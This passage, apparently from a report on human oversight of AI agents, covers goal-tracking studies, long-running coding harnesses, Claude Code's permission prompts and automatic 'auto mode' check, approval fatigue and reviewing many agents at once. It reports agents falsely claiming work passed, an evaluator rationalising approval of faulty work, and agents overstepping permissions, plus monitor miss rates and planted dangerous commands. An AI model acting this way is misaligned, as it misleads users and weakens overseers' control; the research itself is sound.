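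People checked over a hundred of the method's results at each step and accepted more than 92 percent. Six of the nine mistakes in labeling influence credited the wrong party, which matters for the question of who decides what. The main findings held when the researchers deliberately added far more errors than the checks had found.

### Showing people the AI's share

Ten frequent AI users then worked with a chatbot to plan a day trip for visiting parents. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they and the chatbot had each contributed, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated the contributions again.

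| Contribution | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Own part in execution | −1.8 |
| Chatbot's part in execution | +0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goal | +0.2 |
| Chatbot's part in shaping the goal | −0.4 |

The large change was in how people saw their own part in the execution. Their average rating of how much the chatbot had shaped their goal barely changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, so the changes nearly canceled out.

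The survey gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of execution. Choosing the stops on a day trip is a decision about what to do, which might well count as planning in Anthropic's scheme. The participants may therefore have realized that the chatbot had made choices they had thought were their own. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another resolved to write more specific prompts.

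Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had shown them something new. But the study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adjusted their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. One participant objected that the tool did not count the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's options. The objection is fair, because a person who considers five suggestions and rejects four has done more to direct the work than one who accepts the first, even if both end up with the same plan.

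The researchers also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and judge how much two students had relied on a chatbot for an assignment. After using CoTrace, the graduate students revised three of their four estimates of reliance but didn't change any grades. For the student who had relied on the chatbot more, one gave 0 out of 100 and the other gave 100.

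## Keeping the goal in a written record across sessions

The typical coding session in Anthropic's study was short, but an agent building a whole application may need many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts with no memory of the previous shift. It proposes a written handover. In the first session, the agent lists everything the finished program has to do. In every later session, it reads the list, completes one item and updates the record.

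Anthropic developed the method after Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a copy of claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, from a short request. The model ran in a harness, the software and standing instructions that keep a model working on a task. The harness summarized older material when the context window filled up, but this was not enough. Claude tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the program to run again. Later in the project, Claude would see how much already worked and declare the job finished too early.

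### One full cycle

In the first session, the assistant expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. One entry is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, with five steps for checking this. The assistant also writes a script that starts the program, opens a file for progress notes, and saves a first version in git, which keeps the history of a project's files.

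Every later session uses the same model and tools with different opening instructions:

1. It checks which folder it is in, because it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress notes and the recent git history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature still marked as failing.
4. It starts the program and tests the basics, such as sending a message and getting a reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
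5. It builds the chosen feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
6. It marks the feature as passing, saves the new version in git and adds a summary to the progress notes.

According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a demonstration of the same pattern, the first session takes several minutes and each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours. The agent keeps all the records during that time.

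### What the record prevented

Each part of the method addresses a failure that Anthropic had seen.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Declaring the whole project finished too early | The list of features still failing |
| Leaving bugs or undocumented work behind | Git history, progress notes and a basic test at the start of each session |
| Marking a feature as finished too early | Careful testing before the mark changes |
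| Spending time working out how to run the program | The start-up script |

Anthropic reports that browser testing dramatically improved the results, because Claude had often checked its code without noticing that the feature as a whole did not work. Claude still missed some bugs. For example, it could not see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, so features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. The post gives no success rates. The method was designed for web applications, though Anthropic expects some of it to apply to scientific research and financial modeling.

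A wrong "passing" mark does more lasting damage than a missing one, because each session picks from the features still marked as failing. If 5 percent of the marks were wrong, ten of 200 features would be broken but recorded as working, and no later session would pick them. False claims of success are a common problem. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, logged an agent's failures for two weeks. In 27 of 56 cases, the agent had said that something worked and the user found that it did not. The share stayed at about half even as Meiklejohn added safeguards.

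Newer models may report their progress more reliably. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to check every progress claim against an actual result from the session. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports. Meiklejohn's log covers only older models, up to Claude Opus 4.7.

### Who may change the list

The first session writes the feature list, and later sessions may change only the pass marks. Anthropic told them that removing or editing a test is unacceptable. It also stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text file. These measures discourage an agent from deleting a difficult feature to finish, but they don't prevent it.

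Protecting the list also preserves any mistakes in it. Suppose the council employee's assistant had kept such a list for the bus report, and on the first day the list included an unfinished section on school transport. On the third day she decides to leave that section out. If nobody removes the entry, the assistant will find it marked as unfinished in every later session and eventually write the section, so the record itself would cause the drift. The published cycle has no step in which the user revises the list, so she would have to edit it herself or tell the assistant to.

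Anthropic's other guidance covers some kinds of error. A sample instruction in *Prompting best practices* tells the agent to report an incorrect test instead of working around it. The Fable 5 guide lets the agent update its own notes on lessons learned and delete any that turn out to be wrong. An agent can often discover that a test contradicts the program or that a lesson no longer holds, but it has no comparable way to discover that the employee has changed her mind.

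Users also write less of the record than they used to. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company once encouraged people to save things to Claude Code's memory file with a keyboard shortcut, but Claude now saves relevant memories automatically. This saves users effort, but they are less likely to know what is in a record they didn't write.

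Adding instructions does not necessarily improve a record. In its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained conflicting instructions from several sources, such as one to document the code as appropriate and another to add no comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding tests.

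### A planner and an inspector

In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised method with three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator built the program, and an evaluator tested it and reported faults. Before each round of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, and one agreement listed 27 criteria.

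The author tested this with a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced one the author could play, at more than 20 times the cost.

The planner left out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built on it. But it was also instructed to be ambitious, and it expanded a request that named four features into a specification with 16, including music and an AI-assisted level designer. The CoTrace study found that chat assistants also add their own requirements, but here an evaluator then enforced them. The evaluator checked the program only against the specification, so it could not catch places where the specification differed from what the user wanted. The finished program still had no instruction to create characters and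 objects before building a level, a flaw the author found by using it.

The evaluator needed supervision too. In early runs it found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The author read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable.

As models improved, the parts of the harness that kept the model on task became outdated sooner than the written goal and the separate check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit, so the older harness regularly restarted it with an empty context window. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without dividing the work into rounds. The author kept the planner because the generator built less without it, and kept the evaluator because it was still useful on the hardest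 parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button didn't record anything.

### When the project has moved on

A record of past sessions can only contain what happened in them. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) compares the user's prompts and supporting material to a map, and the place where the work happens to the territory. When Claude encounters something missing from the map, it has to guess what the user would want. Some of these gaps arise because the project changes between sessions.

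Çögenli (2026), in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, examined a case of this. Çögenli, an experienced researcher, wrote one scholarly article with Claude Opus 5 and another with GPT-5.6 Sol, both about a founder's project to develop a mobile app with an AI assistant over 843 turns and five sessions. Both articles started from the same question, how the founder had kept the work continuous despite the assistant's limited memory, and used the same opening prompt and the same rules of conduct for the researcher. Neither assistant saw the other's work, and Çögenli compared the two conversations only after finishing both articles.

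Both articles shifted from what the assistant could recall to whether the information was still usable. The one written with Claude became a study of the labor needed to keep it usable. The one written with ChatGPT focused on the project's changing state and distinguished two kinds of gap. A better memory would help with the first, where the founder had already given the assistant the information but it was no longer usable. It would not help with the second, where the assistant had never had the information because events such as a domain purchase or a trademark registration had happened outside the conversation.

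The length of a break did not reliably predict problems. The founder and the assistant resumed after about 50 days without the expected difficulty, but had problems at other times without a comparable break. Available information could also be out of date, or correct but applied to the wrong situation.

While the employee is working on the bus report, the council might publish new passenger figures overnight, or a councillor might tell her in a corridor that the bus company has offered a lower price. An agent that searches the archive could find the figures without her help, and one with access to the founder's accounts might have found the domain purchase. But an agent can learn about the corridor conversation only from the employee, unless someone writes it down.

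The study shows that such gaps exist but doesn't measure how common they are. It covers one founder's project and one article per assistant, which is too little to show whether the models caused the differences between the articles. Çögenli finished the Claude article first and may have carried ideas over to the second, despite a rule against doing so deliberately. Çögenli also both took part in the conversations and analyzed them. A third attempt, with Gemini, was dropped because Gemini undercounted the material and Çögenli could not confirm that it had used all of it.

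A record also needs to show which entries the person has accepted. In the conversations, when ChatGPT proposed testing its current explanation against others, Çögenli replied, "Let's continue." This gave ChatGPT permission to investigate without accepting the explanation. An assistant that logged the reply as agreement with the explanation would have recorded a decision Çögenli hadn't made.

### Storing goals as answers to seven questions

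That distinction is part of a proposal by Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, want people and AI systems to share a lasting record of goals, organized by seven questions. For the bus report, it might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | A neutral report of at most ten pages, using published figures and leaving out school transport |
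| Who? | The council employee |
| Who else? | The councillors, and the department handling school transport |
| When? | Within two weeks |
| Where? | The draft and the council's archive |
| Why? | To help the councillors decide whether to keep the line |
| How? | Chapters on passengers, costs and neighboring towns |

Each goal is linked to the broader goals it serves ("why") and to the smaller ones that would achieve it ("how"). These links form a network because one task can serve several goals. Each entry would also show whether the goal is active, completed or abandoned, how it has changed, and whether the person stated it or the system proposed it.

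When the employee makes a request, the system would identify the goals behind it and retrieve only the relevant details. If she asks for a summary of the costs, it might write for councillors, based on the "who else" entry, and keep the summary short because of the page limit. If a goal substantially changes the scope of an answer, the system would explain how the goal affected the answer and state its assumptions. If plausible readings of her request would lead to very different work, it would ask which she meant. When new information conflicts with a goal, it would propose a revision for her to consider.

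None of the seven questions directly covers what the person has ruled out. School transport fits under "what", but only if someone thinks to put it there. Molinaro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often omitted objectives they later recognized as important, so a seven-box form will not record everything.

They suggest that a system could fill some gaps by inferring goals from documents and activity, although such evidence reflects past work rather than what someone wants to happen next. A system that read the employee's sixteen-page draft might infer that she wants to close the bus line, and then store the drift as her goal. This is a good reason for their rule that an inferred goal should not automatically have the same status as one she has endorsed.

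An agent can fail to follow even a correct record, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge and as happened in the coding logs. A detailed record of each employee's goals could also help a manager monitor them, so the researchers want to limit who can see it. They have not tested whether the scheme improves anyone's work.

### What developers tell agents about scope and questions

An agent with a good written record still has to decide when to consult the person. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec's "Chain of Command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

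Anthropic's prompting guides give developers wording to add to their products. The Fable 5 guide suggests that the agent pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, "a real scope change", or input that only the user can provide, and that it then ask and stop. If the user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud, the agent should give its assessment and change nothing. For an agent running unattended, the suggested wording tells it to go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the original request.

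The general guide also gives product developers two opposite defaults to choose from for unclear requests. Claude can be told either to infer the most useful action and proceed, or to research and recommend without changing anything. The user may not know which default the developer chose.

These rules are better at preventing sudden, serious mistakes than gradual drift. An agent following them would ask before deleting the council's archive, but it would have had no reason to pause over each small addition that made the bus report too long, because each was reversible. To catch that drift, the agent would need a rule tied to the written record, such as comparing the draft with the page limit after every chapter.

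Anthropic also suggests telling the agent not to reopen decisions the user has already made. This spares the user repeated questions, but if the record is out of date, it also makes the agent less likely to ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

### Upkeep against restating

A record saves time only if the work lasts long enough. Suppose the employee needs six minutes to explain the report again at the start of each session. Writing a record takes her 20 minutes, and checking it takes two minutes per session. She saves four minutes a session, so she recovers the 20 minutes after five sessions. Over ten sessions, she spends 40 minutes writing and checking the record instead of 60 minutes explaining the report.

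She could save another 20 minutes by never checking the record. But if one outdated entry leads to an unwanted section that takes an hour to remove, she will have spent more time than if she had restated everything. Restating the goal makes her think about it afresh each time, though she may forget something. A record preserves her decision about school transport even on days when she doesn't think of it.

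Few people would read a long record every session, since 200 features at ten seconds each take over half an hour. A one-page record is also easier to keep correct. In the experiments with changing tasks, a short statement of the current requirements recovered much of the models' lost accuracy.

This effort would be difficult to measure in real projects. When Çögenli and Claude tried to mark off the episodes in which the founder restored continuity, 68 of the 128 acts that fixed a decision fell outside them. The founder kept track of the project while designing, specifying and revising it, so there was no separate block of time to count.

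The assistant can do much of the writing by logging what it did, recording test results and drafting an entry when the employee announces a decision. She still has to confirm the entries about what she wants and add what happened while the assistant was absent. In the bus report, her part might be two lines a day, one of them about the conversation in the corridor.

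## Permission prompts and automatic checks, 2026

A written record tells an agent what the person wants. Many products also make the agent ask for permission before it acts. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it asked about every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The user could stop any wrong step before it did harm, but only by reading every request.

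Many users don't read permission requests carefully. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less closely as they accumulate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One said that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

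On August 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check, called auto mode, for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, many of them probably by reflex. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Without an automatic check, these users often had no check at all. In October, the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps, so it now affects people like the council employee as well as programmers.

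### How the check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks an agent's actions. The agent needs no approval to read files or to edit files inside the project's folder. A second language model checks most other actions, such as running shell commands or changing files elsewhere. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it judges the actions themselves. The model first makes a quick check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

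In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development within a project), and the agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server. The check should block this, because nobody can undo the deletion and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The model has to decide whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help.

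Under LookOut's rule, the assistant would have asked the person in a doubtful case like this. In auto mode, the agent usually receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. The software resumes asking the person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and the check blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user had allowed, and it missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

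If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a check with these error rates would block about five harmless actions for each dangerous one it caught. A person who received that many false alarms might soon ignore all alarms, as Woods's models suggested. Here the agent receives them, and it usually has to make one more attempt after a false alarm.

### One dangerous command for each tester

To compare the check with people, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

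The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the check stopped 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check had let through. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
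| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People alone stopped 143 commands, and the automatic check alone stopped 937. Together they stopped 943, so adding people to the check raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People stopped about 15 percent of the commands that the check stopped, but only 5 percent of those it let through. Some commands probably looked harmless enough that both missed them.

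This calculation assumes that people would be no more attentive if the check handled the routine requests. They might be more attentive, since they would see far fewer requests. If they stopped half of the 116 commands that the check let through, the total would rise to 995. Anthropic's study did not test that arrangement.

People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

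Fatigue during the session also cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six people approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or read the command without understanding what it would do, and a break would not help with either problem.

### Objections to the comparison

The testers worked on projects that were not theirs, in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. A developer with months of work in the project might have read more carefully. It is also unclear how much programming the testers knew, which matters because someone who can't recognize a dangerous command will approve it however carefully they read. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text of its announcement but "paid developers" in a chart caption, quoted by the developer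 Simon Willison (2026).

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. If the planted commands resembled the actions described in the check's rules, the check had an advantage. The check had earlier caught about 83 percent of the 52 real cases, which suggests that the advantage was not large, but Anthropic ran that test too. The company didn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the study cannot show whether people were at least better at letting useful work continue.

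These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't reverse it, because the testers would have had to stop more than six times as many commands to match the check. Willison accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11 percent.

Anthropic's comparison from real use is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

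These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how often sessions were flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged 10 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 0.6 per 10,000 sessions would be seriously harmful with manual approval and 0.7 with auto mode, so the ranking would reverse. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work.

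Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organization depends on. In its account of how it built auto mode, it concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. But people may find it hard to tell whether they are careful enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults without any visible sign. They were often very confident even when they missed those faults, in some cases because they had run only general checks that could not have revealed them.

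### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users rejected only 3 percent of permission requests, but 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Some of the difference is reasonable. If one command in a hundred is unacceptable, a perfect reviewer will reject 1 percent of them. Plans fail more often because they can differ from what somebody wants in many ways. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that people are inattentive, and the planted commands are much better evidence of inattention.

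Rejecting a plan also gives the agent more to work with than refusing a command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user who is not ready to approve a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Many of the rejected plans were probably close to what the user wanted. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who refuses a command may object to that one action or to the whole approach, and they want tools to let users say which.

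A plan is probably also easier to judge than a command. It usually describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows best whether that is the work they want. To judge a command, the user has to know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever instructions the file contains. Such uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reported problems with agents and files that the paper analyzes.

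Timing may help too. A person sees a plan before the work starts, with the steps together, while a permission request interrupts the work to show only one step. The council employee would probably notice a chapter on school transport in her agent's plan, but a request to open a folder of school timetables might mean nothing to her.

People may still read plans poorly. *Waypoint* cites another coding tool, HULA, whose users approved 82 percent of plans, and warns that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents at work. When they reviewed the results, they relied heavily on the plan to tell them what the agent had done. A good plan can therefore make its reader less likely to notice when the agent departs from it.

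Clearer presentation may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Asking about consequences

An experiment with no connection to Anthropic tested requests that describe an action's consequences in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analyzed results from 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering e-mail and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for instance by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

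One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model had allowed eight harmless actions in advance and sent the other ten to the person. Members of the last group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions stopped |
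|---|---|---|
| Person decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model allowed some, person decided on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the first group stopped a far larger share of mistakes than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The plain descriptions may partly explain the difference, but the sessions were also short and the requests were about familiar things. The two studies also counted different kinds of mistake, and a deleted database can do far more harm than an unwanted lounge pass.

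Comparing the second group with the first helps show whether people pay more attention when a check filters out routine requests. Both groups had to decide on all seven excessive actions, but the second group saw eight fewer harmless ones. It was no better at stopping the excessive actions. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about people in their third hour of work.

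The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, but the result was similar without the late recruits. All three groups reported feeling in control.

Step-by-step decisions can still work well when each step involves something the person understands. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used PISTA, an agent that divides its spreadsheet work into steps that the user can inspect and change. They found errors that a review at the end would have missed, and understood the task better. Decisions about the substance of the work, such as how to calculate a cost, give the person more to think about than a long series of technical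 permissions, which mostly just require a click.

### What neither prompts nor checks look for

Permission systems, like the prompting rules described earlier, are better at catching single serious actions than gradual drift. In the bus report, each extra half page was an edit inside the project folder, so auto mode would have allowed it without a check by the second model. The old prompts would have shown the employee each edit, but she would not have learned from a request to change a file that the report was turning into a case for closing the line.

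Salerno and colleagues heard of similar problems in software. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's introductory notes. Both agents stayed within their permissions but did more than their users wanted.

Removing the prompts may also give drift more time to develop. *Running auto mode in production*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. According to the documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A user who turns on auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer questions about what they want. The council employee could restore some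 of those questions by telling the agent to ask her before it adds a chapter or changes the report's scope.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally assumes that people will still be able to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of today's agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, a conclusion they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation from control rooms to agents.

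They argue that users must pursue their own goals while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than anyone can read them. People who cannot keep up rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice in the skills needed to notice that something is wrong.

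Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to train or evaluate later versions. If tired people approve whatever is easiest to read, training could favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, making careful review even harder. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility that no one has observed. Salerno and colleagues have a related concern about tools that learn a user's preferences, since a hundred quick approvals may show only that the user was in a hurry.

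The evidence for skill loss comes mostly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centers, which reported that doctors who perform colonoscopies risk losing skill after exposure to AI. Of their examples, this is the closest to a professional losing an established skill, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centers could have contributed. They also cite a review that linked students' heavy reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain measurements were taken while people were using the tool, so they do not show a lasting loss.

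The evidence of skill loss is more indirect for people who supervise agents. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found code harder to understand when they had not written it, and one struggled even to change a font size. This shows that they were unfamiliar with a particular program, not that their ability to program had declined. Demonstrating skill loss would require testing the same people before and after months of supervising agents.

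Skill loss and approval fatigue also need different remedies. A developer who approves everything after 50 prompts may read carefully again the next morning, but rest will not help someone who has forgotten how to judge a command. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of supports that together cover both problems. The examples here apply them to the bus report.

| Support | Example |
|---|---|
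| Deliberate friction | The employee writes down what she expects the figures to show before she reads the assistant's summary |
| Better-designed decisions | The assistant submits a whole chapter for review after software has checked its length |
| Monitoring of the oversight | A colleague puts a wrong figure in the draft to see whether she catches it |
| Training and practice | She regularly writes a chapter without the assistant |
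| Workload limits | She takes breaks, or shares the reviewing with a colleague |
| Suitable roles | The reviewer knows about rural transport and gains nothing by approving the draft early |

Anthropic used planted errors on its testers. An organization could use the same method to find out whether its own reviewers catch errors, instead of assuming they do because it requires their approval. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

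They have not tested the proposals together, and some would take up users' time or be unpopular. The paper mentions early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. It also answers the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, but an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but not to rule it out.

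Auto mode fits some of these proposals and conflicts with others. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for things that need no judgment, which would save people's attention for decisions that do. Auto mode also automates decisions that take judgment, such as whether "clean up old branches" covers a shared server. But people can hardly have been exercising that judgment under the old prompts if they approved 97 percent of them, mostly without much thought.

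People are likely to keep more of their skill by doing some of the work themselves than by approving an agent's work. Some developers in the earlier survey on delegation already worked without an agent when they wanted to practice a skill.

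## People directing many agents at once, 2026

Permission requests wear people down even when they supervise a single agent, and by 2026 many programmers were running several at once. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined how agents were changing work at the company. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, calendars, Slack activity and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers.

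### Six agent hours for every working hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers added up the running time of sessions that employees had started themselves, including any subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). They then compared the total with a 40-hour week for every employee.

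The average employee's agents therefore ran for about 240 hours a week. This total counts each agent's time separately. One request that started twelve subagents for half an hour would add six hours, so the average employee didn't necessarily have six agents working throughout the day. The researchers left out only waits of more than 30 minutes, so the total may still include shorter idle periods.

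Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. The article's headline, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an employee. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck on how much the agents can produce.

### More than anyone could read

The researchers also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their own agents wrote in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

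reading hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

Hochstein lists the results for four departments. The numbers of words and tokens in the table come from working the formula backward.

| Department | Reading time for one week's output | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 390,000 | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 645,000 | 860,000 |
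| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 6.4 million | 8.5 million |

An engineer who spent 40 hours a week doing nothing but reading would get through about 9 percent of the output, and one who spent one workday a week on it would get through about 2 percent.

Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of what an agent writes is probably intermediate material, such as an early version of a program that it later replaces. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for ordinary prose, and checking a contract or a program takes longer. The estimate therefore shows that engineers cannot read everything, but not how much they should have read.

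The 16-page final draft of the bus report might have 8,000 words and take the council employee about half an hour to read. If her agent wrote ten times as much while preparing it, she could reasonably skip nearly all of that other text. But the part she skipped might include the agent's reason for choosing three towns that had closed their rural lines.

A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers still described supervising Claude closely. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of their work. One was enthusiastic about using Claude when its work was much easier to check than to produce. By August 2026, agents were producing far more than engineers could check by reading, so the engineers needed other ways to supervise them.

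### Managing the agents

What Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", managing the agents instead of doing the task, rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29 percent.

These figures are rough, because an automatic classifier produced them from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. They are shares of sessions, not of working time, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, describes the 22 percent as time. Still, Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that a fifth of employees' answers to an open survey question described a role "shifting from actually doing work to managing Claudes".

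The study's examples of meta-work give different parts of the three jobs to machines:

| Meta-work | What the machine takes over | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a specification for a run with many agents | Part of holding the frame, since every agent can consult the same written goal | Decides the goal and keeps it up to date |
| Having one agent review another's output | Noticing departures from the specification, and correcting some of them | Notices when the specification itself is wrong |
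| Having an agent sort the other agents' requests | Part of noticing, since it chooses what the person sees first | Judges each problem and decides what to do |
| Building dashboards and other monitoring tools | Collecting signs of trouble | Works out what they mean and corrects course |

The person always decides what the work is for. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein notes that the company has about 17 engineers for every product manager, who usually decides what a product should do, so engineers there probably have to make more of those decisions themselves. The share of juniors among the company's new technical staff has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and Hochstein worries that if the whole industry does the same, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

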